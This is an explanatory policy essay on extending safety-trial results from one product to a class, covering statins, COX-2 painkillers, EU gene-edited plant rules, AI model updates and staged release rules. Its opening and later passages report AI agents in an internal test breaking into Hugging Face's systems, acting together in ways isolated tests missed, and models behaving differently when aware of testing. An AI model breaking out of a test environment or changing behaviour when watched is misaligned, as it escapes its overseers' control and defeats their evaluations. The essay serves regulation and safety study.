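Participants in the biology trial had consented, an ethics board had approved the work, and safety officers oversaw the low-risk materials. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Once the agents could reach Hugging Face's systems, the test was in effect a release, regardless of what OpenAI had intended. An approval requirement at a model's public launch would have come too late to prevent this.

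Before a test begins, developers need separate evidence that they can contain the system, and that evidence should be stronger when the system is more capable or more copies are running. European law treats a field trial of a genetically modified crop as a release into the environment, so the developer needs consent before planting. A company that sets thousands of agents to practise hacking in an evaluation should take similar care, even if it never sells the model.

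## Extending the result from one product to a class

The July break-in was evidence about one company's agents in one kind of test. A rule for AI agents in general would also cover models that other companies trained on other data. Regulators make the same extension when they put one warning on a group of painkillers or exempt a category of gene-edited plants from assessment. They assume that products in the class differ little in the respect that matters, and a trial of one product provides no evidence about whether that assumption is true.

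### Why a bigger trial doesn't help

Suppose the true effects of the drugs in a class vary around a class average with standard deviation t. Investigators test one drug in a trial with standard error s, the typical size of the error due to chance. A regulator who knows nothing else about the class average wants to predict the effect of an untested drug in the class.

The prediction can be wrong for three reasons. The trial result differs from the first drug's true effect by about s, the first drug differs from the class average by about t, and so does the second drug. If these differences are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the prediction is

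s² + t² + t² = s² + 2t²

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.3, this comes to 0.19, a standard deviation of 0.44. The regulator is more than four times as uncertain about the second drug as about the first. A trial with a million patients would reduce s almost to zero, but the standard deviation for the second drug would fall only to 0.42.

Testing more products helps more. If investigators have tested k products so thoroughly that s is negligible, the variance of the prediction is t²(1 + 1/k). With ten products, the standard deviation is 0.31. It can't fall below 0.3, because the new drug will still differ from the average by an unknown amount.

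The table applies these figures to heart attacks. The effect is the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. In each row, the average result so far is a risk ratio of 1, meaning no extra risk.

| Drug and evidence | Standard deviation | 95% range for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tested drug, one trial | 0.10 | 0.82–1.22 |
| Untested drug, one trial of another drug | 0.44 | 0.43–2.35 |
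| Untested drug, one enormous trial of another drug | 0.42 | 0.44–2.30 |
| Untested drug, ten other drugs tested thoroughly | 0.31 | 0.54–1.85 |

All these calculations require a value for t, which investigators can't estimate from one product, just as they can't tell how much heights vary from one person's height. An estimate from only a few products is poor. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a common correction for predicting the result of a new study, which works equally well for a new product. Investigators normally multiply the standard deviation by 1.96 to get a 95% range. With the correction, they multiply it by about 2.3 if they have ten results and by 12.7 if they have three. With two results, they can't calculate a range.

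The new product must also resemble the others. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* limits such predictions to studies that are "sufficiently similar" to those already analysed. For a drug, this means the regulator has no prior reason to expect it to be an outlier.

### What can replace more products

Regulators seldom have ten thoroughly tested products, but they may know that the products can differ only so much. For example, they approve a generic drug, which has the same active ingredient as the original, without repeating the large trials if it produces nearly the same concentration in the blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's concentration to the original's must usually lie between 80% and 125%. If a regulator knew that no two drugs in the earlier example differed by more than 0.1, the 95% range for an untested drug after a single trial would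 be about ±0.3 instead of ±0.85.

A shared mechanism can also justify a small t, but only for effects that the mechanism produces. Statins all lower cholesterol because they block the same enzyme in the liver, but each may also have effects that the others don't. The same class can therefore have a small t for its main benefit and a large one for a side effect. When the FDA accepts trials of related drugs as confirmation that a new drug works, it relies on the action that the class shares. Those trials are much weaker evidence that the new drug is safe.

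### Cerivastatin and the other statins

In August 2001 Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, one of six statins then on sale. Furberg and Pitt (2001), in *Withdrawal of cerivastatin*, reported that it had been linked to 52 deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure. The United States had 31 of the deaths and 385 non-fatal cases among about 700,000 users. Many of those who died had taken the highest dose or had combined cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats.

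Regulators had approved cerivastatin because it improved blood fats, as the other statins did. Some of the other statins also had good evidence of long-term safety. In three trials, almost 10,000 patients took pravastatin, most of them for years, and none was diagnosed with rhabdomyolysis. By the rule of three, that limits pravastatin's rate to about 3 in 10,000 patients. The American reports for cerivastatin amount to about 6 cases per 10,000 users. Trials of cerivastatin as large as those of pravastatin would probably have found several cases if they had included doses and drug combinations similar to those of the American users.

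A later study, *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004), used the records of 252,460 patients in 11 American health plans. For people taking a single drug, the rate was 0.44 cases per 10,000 patient-years on atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin, and 5.34 on cerivastatin. The cerivastatin figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 13.68. When patients also took a fibrate, the group of drugs that includes gemfibrozil, the rate was about 1,000 per 10,000 patient-years on cerivastatin and about 6 on the other three statins.

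The three other statins had similar risks, so anyone who had estimated t from them would have got a small number and expected cerivastatin to be safe. The usual prediction formula assumes that product effects follow a normal distribution, which makes such an outlier look almost impossible. A regulator who relies on the formula should therefore also ask whether anything about the new drug, such as its dose or its interactions with other drugs, could make it an outlier.

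Treating statins as one class could also have led regulators to withdraw all six because of cerivastatin, and patients would have lost drugs that large trials had shown to prevent heart attacks and deaths. Furberg and Pitt wanted evidence from long trials of each drug. The FDA had also sent warning letters to the makers of atorvastatin and fluvastatin for implying that their drugs had the proven benefits of older statins. Later trials found that atorvastatin does prevent heart attacks, so the class was a good guide to this benefit, though not to muscle damage.

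### The dispute over COX-2 inhibitors

When Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, two similar drugs, celecoxib and valdecoxib, were still on sale in the United States. All three are COX-2 inhibitors, which mainly block one of the two enzymes that older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block. Both the older drugs and the COX-2 inhibitors are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). Regulators had to decide whether the heart risk found with rofecoxib was limited to that drug, shared by other COX-2 inhibitors, or common to all NSAIDs.

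The consumer group Public Citizen wanted both remaining drugs off the market. Its *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib* argued that a proposed mechanism for how these drugs made blood clots more likely suggested a risk across the whole class. In February 2005 the European regulator also concluded that the risk was a class effect of COX-2 inhibitors, although Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, noted that the regulator presented no new data.

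The rofecoxib trial illustrates how much one bad result can justify. The risk ratio was about 1.9, and with 46 events against 26, the standard error of the log risk ratio was about 0.25. If t is 0.3 and the regulator knows nothing else, there is about a 90% chance that an untested drug of the same class raises the risk at all, but the 95% range for that drug's risk ratio is 0.7 to 5. The regulator would have good reason to suspect a shared harm and little idea of its size.

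Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), reviewed the trials of the other drugs in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The table gives some of their figures for heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease or similar causes.

| Drug | Comparator | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib, 200 mg twice a day | Placebo | 2.5 |
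| Celecoxib, 400 mg twice a day | Placebo | 3.4 |
| Celecoxib, 400 mg once a day | Placebo | 1.1 |
| Lumiracoxib | Naproxen | 1.44 |
| Lumiracoxib | Ibuprofen | 0.79 |
| Etoricoxib | Diclofenac | 1.07 |

The celecoxib figures come from two nearly identical trials. Patients in the first and third rows took the same total daily dose, but their results were very different. Because the results for one drug varied so much, Jenkins and Seligman couldn't rank the drugs by risk.

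They concluded that the evidence best fit a class effect of all NSAIDs, including the older ones. Most large trials had found no clear difference between COX-2 inhibitors and older drugs, so if the new drugs were riskier than placebo, the older ones might be too. The suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weak because most older NSAIDs had never been tested against placebo in a long trial. The boundary of the narrower class, COX-2 inhibitors, was also unclear, because diclofenac, which doctors usually counted among the older drugs, overlapped with them in how selectively it blocked the COX-2 enzyme.

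Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Cardio Risk Is Class Effect, But Varies By Drug And Dose* reports that the FDA's outside advisers thought a class effect was likely, but several doubted that the data justified a statement about the whole class.

Jenkins and Seligman recommended a prominent heart warning for every prescription NSAID but decided drug by drug which should stay on sale. They wanted valdecoxib withdrawn because it also caused severe skin reactions and had no proven advantage, but thought celecoxib could stay. This was a sensible way to treat the drugs as a class, because an unnecessary warning on one safe drug does less damage than withdrawing every drug, and no drug gained approval based on another drug's record.

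### Europe's rule for gene-edited plants

In June 2026 the EU adopted a rule that exempts a class of plants from risk assessment, including plants nobody has made yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose developers changed DNA at chosen places or added DNA from plants that breeders could cross with the crop. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the older GMO law. The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*.

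Category 1 is for plants that the EU considers equivalent to conventional ones. They have to meet these conditions:

- Each targeted change replaces or inserts at most 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), or deletes any number.
- No protein-coding sequence has more than three such changes.
- Longer inserted sequences must already exist in plants that breeders can use, and must not break up a gene in a way unknown among those plants.
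- There are at most 20 changes per set of chromosomes. A plant with two sets can have 40, and bread wheat, which has six, can have 120.

A developer proves that a plant meets the conditions for category 1, and officials check the proof before any field trial. They do not assess the plant's risks, and the result of a field trial would not change its status. Under the 2001 directive, developers had to justify each wider release with evidence from the previous one. For category 1 plants, the EU relies on the DNA instead. Ordinary seed and food laws still apply, including a risk assessment if a food's composition changes significantly. Other gene-edited plants go into category 2 and still need authorisation, though developers may have to supply less data than for older GMOs.

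The regulation keeps plants out of category 1 if their developers intend them to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. It cites resistant weeds and heavier spraying as reasons for excluding herbicide-tolerant plants, but says these problems can arise whichever breeding technique produced the crop. That fits the Farm Scale Evaluations, in which the harm came from the way farmers sprayed the crops. By that logic, the exclusion should also cover conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops, which can cause the same problems but fall outside the regulation.

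The scientific case for the exemption comes mainly from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, wrote for its expert panel that the same types and numbers of changes already occur in nature and in conventional breeding. A maize plant typically has 20 to 30 new mutations that its parents lacked. Breeders who use radiation or chemicals cause 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, and their plants need no GMO assessment. The panel had found no additional hazards from the new techniques. It called the proposed limit of 20 changes per plant conservative, but it was not judging the higher limits that the EU adopted. Even 120 changes are far fewer than radiation can cause.

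Jessica Polfjärd, who led the negotiations for Parliament, told Agriland that the techniques were safe and would help farmers grow hardier crops with fewer pesticides.

The French food safety agency, ANSES, had criticised the proposed conditions as lacking a sufficient scientific basis. One objection was that the size of a genetic change doesn't show what it does. Altering a single DNA letter, for example, can disable a gene. EFSA's panel agreed, but answered that this is equally true in conventional breeding and that the conditions were "not meant to define levels of risk".

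Koller (2025), in *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding*, argues that counting genetic changes ignores where in the genome they occur. Natural mutations are rarer in some important genes, partly because cells repair those genes well. The gene-editing tool CRISPR can cut the same place repeatedly until the cell makes a faulty repair, which leaves a mutation. It can also separate genes that lie so close together that plants nearly always inherit them as a group. Suppose a developer wants five mutations, each found in one plant in a million. Finding all five together by chance would take about 10³⁰ plants. A conventional breeder could find them one at a time and combine them by crossing, but that is slow, and may be practically impossible if the genes are close together.

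EFSA has strong evidence on whether plants can tolerate this many random changes without becoming dangerous, but weaker evidence on deliberate combinations, which developers choose for their large effect on the plant. In terms of the model, the EU is assuming that t is no larger among category 1 plants than among conventional varieties. Few gene-edited plants are on the market yet, so nobody can check this assumption by comparing many of them.

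The class is also broad. *Complexity Meets Risk* points out that the exemption extends to wild species, while regulators have so far assessed only about 25 genetically modified plant species, mostly crops. A change that is harmless in maize, which survives poorly without farmers, might help a wild grass to spread. Breeders can also cross two category 1 plants and keep the changes from both. The offspring stay in category 1 without a new check, even if the combined changes exceed the limit.

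If the assumption turns out to be wrong for some plant, the problem may be hard to trace. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database must list the plants, but food made from them needs no label. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group SAFE told AgNavigator that the plants would be "invisible and undetectable". *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026) concludes that monitoring will be impossible because companies don't have to supply a detection method. "Impossible" is too strong, since the regulation requires a monitoring programme and the seed labels help, but linking a slow ecological change to one variety would be hard. ANSES's *New genomic techniques (NGTs)* proposed a middle course, with case-by-case assessment that becomes stricter as the potential risk increases, followed by monitoring.

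### What makes AI models a class

A regulator of AI models first has to decide what counts as the same product. If two copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers it learns in training), a test of one is good evidence about the other when both run under the same conditions. But the conditions can matter a great deal, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biology filters. The product being tested is therefore the weights together with the instructions, filters and tools.

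Ten apps built on the same model also don't count as ten products in the formula. If the model has a fault, all ten may share it, so testing them reveals little about how models from other companies vary.

A regulator can instead define a class by the computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model was presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer had extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers know how many operations they used before anyone has tested the model, so the threshold is a convenient way to decide who has to run tests. Similar computing power is a poor reason to apply one model's safety result to another, because two companies can use the same amount with different data and safety training.

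Measured capability is a better guide to whether some results extend to another model. If two models give equally good advice on laboratory work, a trial of one is fairly good evidence of how much the other could help a beginner, provided both are willing to answer. Equal capability is weak evidence that two models behave alike. Even successive versions from one company can behave differently, as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 did in the small experiment on test awareness.

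A class based on use might, for example, group all systems that renew prescriptions. These systems share a comparator and many possible harms, so the regulator can require the same tests of each. But a good result for Doctronic's system would not show that a competitor's system asks patients the right questions about bleeding.

All four definitions can help a regulator decide which systems need testing. The regulator can apply the result to another system only if it has the same weights, safeguards and tools and a similar use, or if separate evidence shows that the differences don't matter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of t for the behaviour of frontier models, and companies replace the models so quickly that an estimate might soon be out of date.

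### When an update voids the result

Regulators of medical AI have had to handle products that change after approval. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes, explains how it will test each one and what result would be acceptable, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

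Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in adults' brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Using the software for children would be a new use outside the plan. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems that keep learning after sale don't need a new assessment for changes the company planned and documented at the first one.

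A developer of a general-purpose model can list the kinds of change that would invalidate an earlier test result, even if it can't predict every use.

| Change | Results that no longer apply | Results that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Tests of behaviour, and of any skill the new examples could teach | Few, until quick tests show little change |
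| New tools, such as web access | Tests of what the model can do and what damage it can cause | Tests of what the model knows |
| Removed safeguards | Tests run with the safeguards on | Tests run without them |
| New users or a new purpose | Rates of harm in real use | Tests of general ability |

Fine-tuning needs the most caution because it changes the weights. Developers should also test the final version, not just its parts, because changes can interact, as they may have in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

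New tools can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one. For example, a model that could only suggest deleting the wrong file can delete it once it controls a computer. A channel for communicating with other agents should also count as a new tool, because tests of isolated agents would not have covered what OpenAI's agents did together in July 2026.

Whether a test result still holds after a safeguard is removed depends on whether the safeguard was on during the test. The biology trial in Boston used models without the companies' safety classifiers, so switching those classifiers off later would not invalidate its result. A test run with the classifiers on would have to be repeated. Developers can keep their results valid for longer by also testing the least protected version that anyone is likely to use.

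After updating a system, the developer can sometimes run quick tests instead of repeating a trial of several months. The developer can keep the old result if the scores stay within limits set beforehand, but only if the tests measure what mattered in the trial. Each update also has to be compared with the version that went through the trial. If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, and accepts a drop of one percentage point each time, twelve monthly updates could reduce a system's accuracy from 95% to 83% without failing a check.

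Regulators can apply these rules only if they know about the changes. A rule based on version numbers would have missed the change that SecureBio noticed in an Anthropic model. People who can download a model's weights can fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards without telling anyone. A test result for such a model is useful to a regulator only if the testers tried those changes themselves.

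## Setting the rule for release, further testing or withdrawal

Passing a trial isn't enough to justify releasing a product, even when the result still applies to it. A regulator also has to consider how much good the product would do if it were safe, how much damage it would do if it weren't, how likely it seemed to be unsafe before the trial, and how often such a trial would detect an unsafe product.

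### When a pass is good enough

Suppose a safe product is worth +1 to society and an unsafe one −20, and 10% of the products that reach the regulator are unsafe. Releasing a product untested is worth, on average,

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

so the regulator should refuse. Now suppose a trial detects 80% of unsafe products and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the regulator releases every product that passes and no others, the average value is

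0.9 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = +0.41

If the trial detects only 30% of unsafe products, the same policy is worth 0.81 − 1.40 = −0.59, and the regulator should refuse even the products that pass. The policy breaks even at a detection rate of about 60%.

Releasing a single product is worthwhile if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Passing the better trial lowers that chance from 10% to 2.4%, while passing the weaker one lowers it only to 8%.

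The table shows how the required detection rate changes with the prior and the stakes. The trial still wrongly fails 10% of safe products.

| Share of products that are unsafe | Value of an unsafe product | Value of releasing untested | Detection rate at which a pass justifies release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −20 | +0.79 | Any |
| 10% | −20 | −1.1 | 60% |
| 30% | −20 | −5.3 | 90% |
| 10% | −100 | −9.1 | 92% |
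| 10% | −1,000 | −99.1 | 99.2% |

In the first row, a weak trial is worse than no trial. Releasing only the products that pass is worth 0.75, compared with 0.79 for releasing everything, because the trial catches only 30% of unsafe products and blocks 10% of safe ones.

The required detection rate determines how many users a pilot needs. Suppose an unsafe product seriously injures one user in 1,000, and a single case in the pilot is enough to show that it is unsafe. A pilot with 250 users then detects 22% of unsafe products, one with 900 detects about 60%, and one with 4,800 detects 99.2%. So when the harm is 50 times worse, the pilot needs only about five times as many users.

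That encouraging result applies only to harms that a bigger pilot can reveal. If one unsafe product in five does damage only at full scale or after many years, pilots can detect at most 80% of unsafe products. No pilot of any size would then justify release if the harm to society from an unsafe product exceeded about 40.

### Further testing and the cost of delay

The regulator can also ask for a second trial. If a product has to pass two independent trials, each with an 80% detection rate, the policy's value rises from +0.41 to +0.65. But the second trial delays release. If the product has a useful life of ten years, with its benefits and harms spread evenly over that time, each year of delay removes a tenth of the value. The second trial is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about 3.7 years.

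For a product that has passed only the weaker trial, however, the alternative to further testing is refusal, which has a value of zero. A follow-up trial with an 80% detection rate would raise the value to +0.45, and some of that gain would remain even after a delay of several years. Delay is therefore a strong objection to further testing only when the existing evidence already justifies release.

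People can die while regulators wait, as Kalra warned Congress about driverless cars. Stricter rules may also discourage companies from developing products. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patients would never know which implants they had missed, so regulators hear much more about harmful products than about useful ones that were never developed.

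### How large a pilot should be

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the choice between general release and a pilot. Their model is meant for AI, but the mathematics would apply to many products. In the first of two periods, the regulator either allows general release or limits the number of users. In the second, it uses the pilot's results to approve the product for everyone or order its withdrawal. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harms at the start, the regulator should allow general release immediately.

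Otherwise each pilot user costs society something on average, but the pilot may produce useful information. The probability that it does is

π(n) = (n/κ)^α if n is below κ, and 1 otherwise

where n is the number of pilot users and κ is the smallest number that guarantees an answer. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the first few users reveal a lot. If α is 0.5, a pilot with a quarter of κ users has half the chance of producing an answer that a full-sized one has.

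The best pilot size is

n = κ × min{(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

where N is the whole population. Λ compares what the information is worth with what it costs. It is the expected later gain per person from being able to approve or withdraw the product, divided by the expected loss per pilot user, and multiplied by the weight of the second period relative to the first.

With the figures from the release decision above, the average loss per pilot user is 1.1. If a pilot that produces information is as good as the trial with an 80% detection rate, the later gain is 0.41 per person. If the two periods also count equally, Λ is 0.41/1.1, or 0.37. With a population of one million, κ at 500,000 and α at 0.5, the formula gives a pilot of about 69,500 people.

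| Pilot users | Expected loss during the pilot | Chance of an answer | Expected later gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 14% | 58,000 | +47,000 |
| 69,500 | 76,400 | 37% | 152,800 | +76,400 |
| 200,000 | 220,000 | 63% | 259,300 | +39,300 |
| 500,000 | 550,000 | 100% | 410,000 | −140,000 |

The largest pilot is certain to produce an answer, but it exposes too many people for the answer to be worth it. The results are also very sensitive to the assumptions. If the second period counted twice as much as the first, the best pilot would be four times as large. Nobody knows α or κ for a real product, so a regulator can use the model to see what a pilot's size should depend on, but not to calculate the size exactly.

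Under the formula, at least a small pilot is always optimal because the model leaves out fixed costs. If setting up the pilot in the example cost more than 76,400, the regulator should neither test nor release the product. Fixed costs are also a reason to exempt minor changes from testing. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo compared testing every algorithm to repeating a clinical trial "because you changed the color of an aspirin pill".

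### Why limit users instead of taxing harm

Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the damage it does to others, so that it takes that damage into account. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, but fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

Suppose the product brings each user a benefit of 1, which the developer collects. If the product is unsafe, it also causes each user harm of 21, for a net value of −20. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, but the developer thinks the chance is 1%. A developer who must pay for all harm expects to make 1 − 0.01 × 21 = 0.79 per user and would release the product to everyone. The regulator expects a net value of 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1 per user.

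The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. That would stop the immediate general release. But the developer would still be too confident that the pilot will go well, and would want a larger pilot than the regulator does. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are.

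A limit on users avoids this problem. Any developer more optimistic than the regulator will want at least as many users as the limit allows, so the regulator gets the pilot it wants without knowing the developer's beliefs. The limit also works if the developer could never pay for a disaster, whereas the threat of damages beyond its means does little to deter a developer that expects to go bankrupt.

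Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which weakens their argument. If the developer in the example is right about the 1%, limiting the pilot to 69,500 people deprives the other 930,500 of 0.79 each, a total loss of about 735,000. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making companies pay for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can trace the harm to its source.

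### What the pilot has to reveal

The model assumes that total harm is proportional to the number of users, which rules out harms that grow faster than use.

It also assumes that the harm in the pilot differs from the long-run harm only by random error that averages zero. But a short pilot usually understates slow harms, such as rofecoxib's heart risk. If half of the unsafe products that a trial would otherwise detect do no visible harm until after it ends, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and releasing the products that pass is worth −0.39 instead of +0.41.

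The regulator can make the pilot longer, or look for an early sign of the later harm, such as resistance genes in insects before a crop fails. If neither is possible, it should use the lower detection rate in the release decision, however well the pilot went.

### When nobody can undo a release

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator can fully reverse the first period's release. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Λ is then zero, and so is the best pilot size, because there is no later decision for the pilot's information to improve. The regulator allows general release if the expected value is positive today and otherwise forbids it. In the example, it forbids release.

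This fits a product that spreads beyond the pilot, such as a plant whose seeds blow into neighbouring fields. It is too pessimistic for an implant that surgeons can't safely remove, because the regulator can still protect everyone who hasn't received one. Suppose the pilot users in the numerical example have to keep the product in the second period. A pilot of 69,500 people would then produce a net loss of about 11,000, but a pilot of 16,000 would still produce a net gain of about 37,000.

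Gans reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the population that uses the product in the first period. If the regulator can withdraw the product, the best choice is to release it to everyone or to nobody. Everyone should get it if the probability that it is harmful is at most

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where b is the benefit per user, d is the damage if the product is harmful, and δ is the weight of the second period. (Gans's draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 21 and δ = 0.95, the limit is 8.9%. If use taught the regulator nothing, it would be 4.8%. The chance to learn and then withdraw therefore justifies accepting almost twice the risk.

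If nobody can reverse the first release, a partial release is best under the same figures in Gans's model. The regulator should start with about 60% of the population at a 4% risk of harm, about 47% at 5%, and nobody at 7%. Learning keeps some of its value because the regulator can still decide about the remaining users. This gives the regulator a reason to hold some users back when it would otherwise have released the product to everyone, and a reason to try the product when it would otherwise have narrowly refused it.

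The two models lead to such different pilots partly because they rest on different assumptions about learning. In Gans's model, halving the number of users halves the chance of an answer, while Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal the most. Either assumption can be right, depending on how rare the harm is. If it affects one user in a million, 10,000 users have a 1% chance of including a case and 20,000 have a 2% chance, which is close to Gans's assumption. If it affects one in 1,000, the first 3,000 users already have a 95% chance of including a case, and adding more users reveals little.

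### Learning by waiting

Some evidence arrives with time even if few people use the product, because laboratory work continues and other countries may publish their results. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that could spread through the whole economy and might prove disastrous. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the technology should spread slowly at first and faster later.

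In their illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each industry using the technology. Half of those industries can't switch back to the old technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every industry.

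If a new technology raises growth to 3.8%, the best path to full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also makes output in the distant future matter more relative to today's, so a short delay matters little overall. That reasoning suits an economy planned over a century, but it does not help a patient who will die before a drug is approved.

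When a regulator can't set a separate tax for each industry, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a sandbox based on potential harm. Industries where a failure would do little damage may use the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date. A uniform tax could slow adoption everywhere, but the first adopters might still be companies in dangerous industries that expect others to suffer most of the damage.

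These results assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and points out that a laboratory can miss the ways people adapt. For example, AI that writes essays might make students work less at first but later give them new ways to learn. If a harm appears only through use, waiting without a pilot delays release and provides no information about the harm.

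### Limits that rise with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They find that the rule with the best worst-case result combines a fixed entry fee with a hard limit on how far the developer may go.

The fee stays the same however much the developer does, so it does not distort the developer's decision to stop if bad news arrives before the limit. The limit is there because a developer who sees no disaster may grow slightly more confident at each step and continue past the point where a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a firm limit, worst-case losses can be unbounded.

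If the regulator is learning too, it should raise or lower the limit based on its own evidence, not a developer's assurances. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend the argument to evidence that comes from both use and waiting. The best rule is then a cap on the scale of use in each period, which the regulator sets as evidence arrives. They also prove that, of the rules with this worst-case guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator will always have reason to keep following.

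That matters because a company with millions of users can press a regulator to drop a rule that suited an earlier stage. But a regulator with good reason to trust a developer might do better on average with a looser rule than with one chosen for its worst-case guarantee. Both papers assume that use is irreversible. If a product can be withdrawn, the regulator should be ready to reduce the number of current users as well as to stop new ones.

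### The parts of a usable gate

A regulator can use these results in a release rule with five parts: thresholds fixed beforehand, independent review of the results, staged limits on deployment, monitoring, and a tested way to withdraw the product.

The thresholds should cover release, further testing and withdrawal. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of serious harm is 1 in 1,000 users, and the pilot has 3,000 users. The regulator could agree in advance to move the product to the next stage if there are no cases of serious harm, keep the pilot at its current size if there are one to seven, and withdraw the product if there are eight or more. A product with exactly the highest acceptable rate would have about a 1% chance of being withdrawn and a 5% chance of moving to the next stage. A product with a tenth of that rate would have a 74% chance of moving to the next stage.

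Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no such numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the difference a threshold made in hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a test in two of ten attempts, which triggered extra safeguards under the company's rules. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten but triggered no safety protocol, because Anthropic had no threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic restricted that model's release anyway, but a release rule shouldn't depend on a company choosing to be careful.

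The rule also has to define release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Amazon's promise not to deploy dangerous models without safeguards covers use inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so the definition should clearly include internal use.

Someone with no stake in the result should read the evidence, including the raw records. Utah and California both relied mainly on the companies' own accounts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes independent tests of AI models, after which a regulator could authorise release or require more tests, safeguards or training.

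The rule of three gives a rough guide to how many users each stage of a release should allow. If 1,000 users have no serious harm, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 1,000, so a next stage with 10,000 users should have at most about 30 cases. If those 10,000 also have none, the same limit of about 30 applies to a stage with 100,000. With six months at each stage, a product could go from 1,000 users to a million in 18 months. If the regulator only tripled the number of users each time, each step would risk about nine cases, but reaching a million would take three and a half years. Either way, each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear.

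The choice of users matters as well as their number. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), for example, models when an AI company should give a new model to people who defend computer systems before attackers can get it.

Monitoring needs its own thresholds and someone with the power to act on them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing an AI agent first on replays of known failures and in simulations, then running it where it can read live data but not act on it. A small live release follows, and the previous version is restored automatically if the agent breaks a set limit. For a drug or a crop, a person usually has to decide whether to withdraw it, so the regulator should name that person and set a deadline in advance.

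Withdrawal can be partial. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes between removing a new AI component immediately, returning it to testing, and restricting it to less risky settings, as California did with Waymo's cars.

A company should rehearse its withdrawal during the pilot, for example by switching the product off in one district and measuring how long that takes and who loses a service they need. In the release decision at the start, an unsafe product was worth −20. If a tested withdrawal would stop nine-tenths of the damage, an unsafe product would be worth −2, and releasing the product untested would be worth +0.7 instead of −1.1. If the withdrawal failed when needed, the value would still be −1.1, so the regulator should count a withdrawal method only if it has worked in practice.

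A company cannot recall an AI model once it has published the weights. It can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using them and pass them on. Kellogg Insight similarly argued that the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, is nearly impossible to withdraw because so many other programs already use it.

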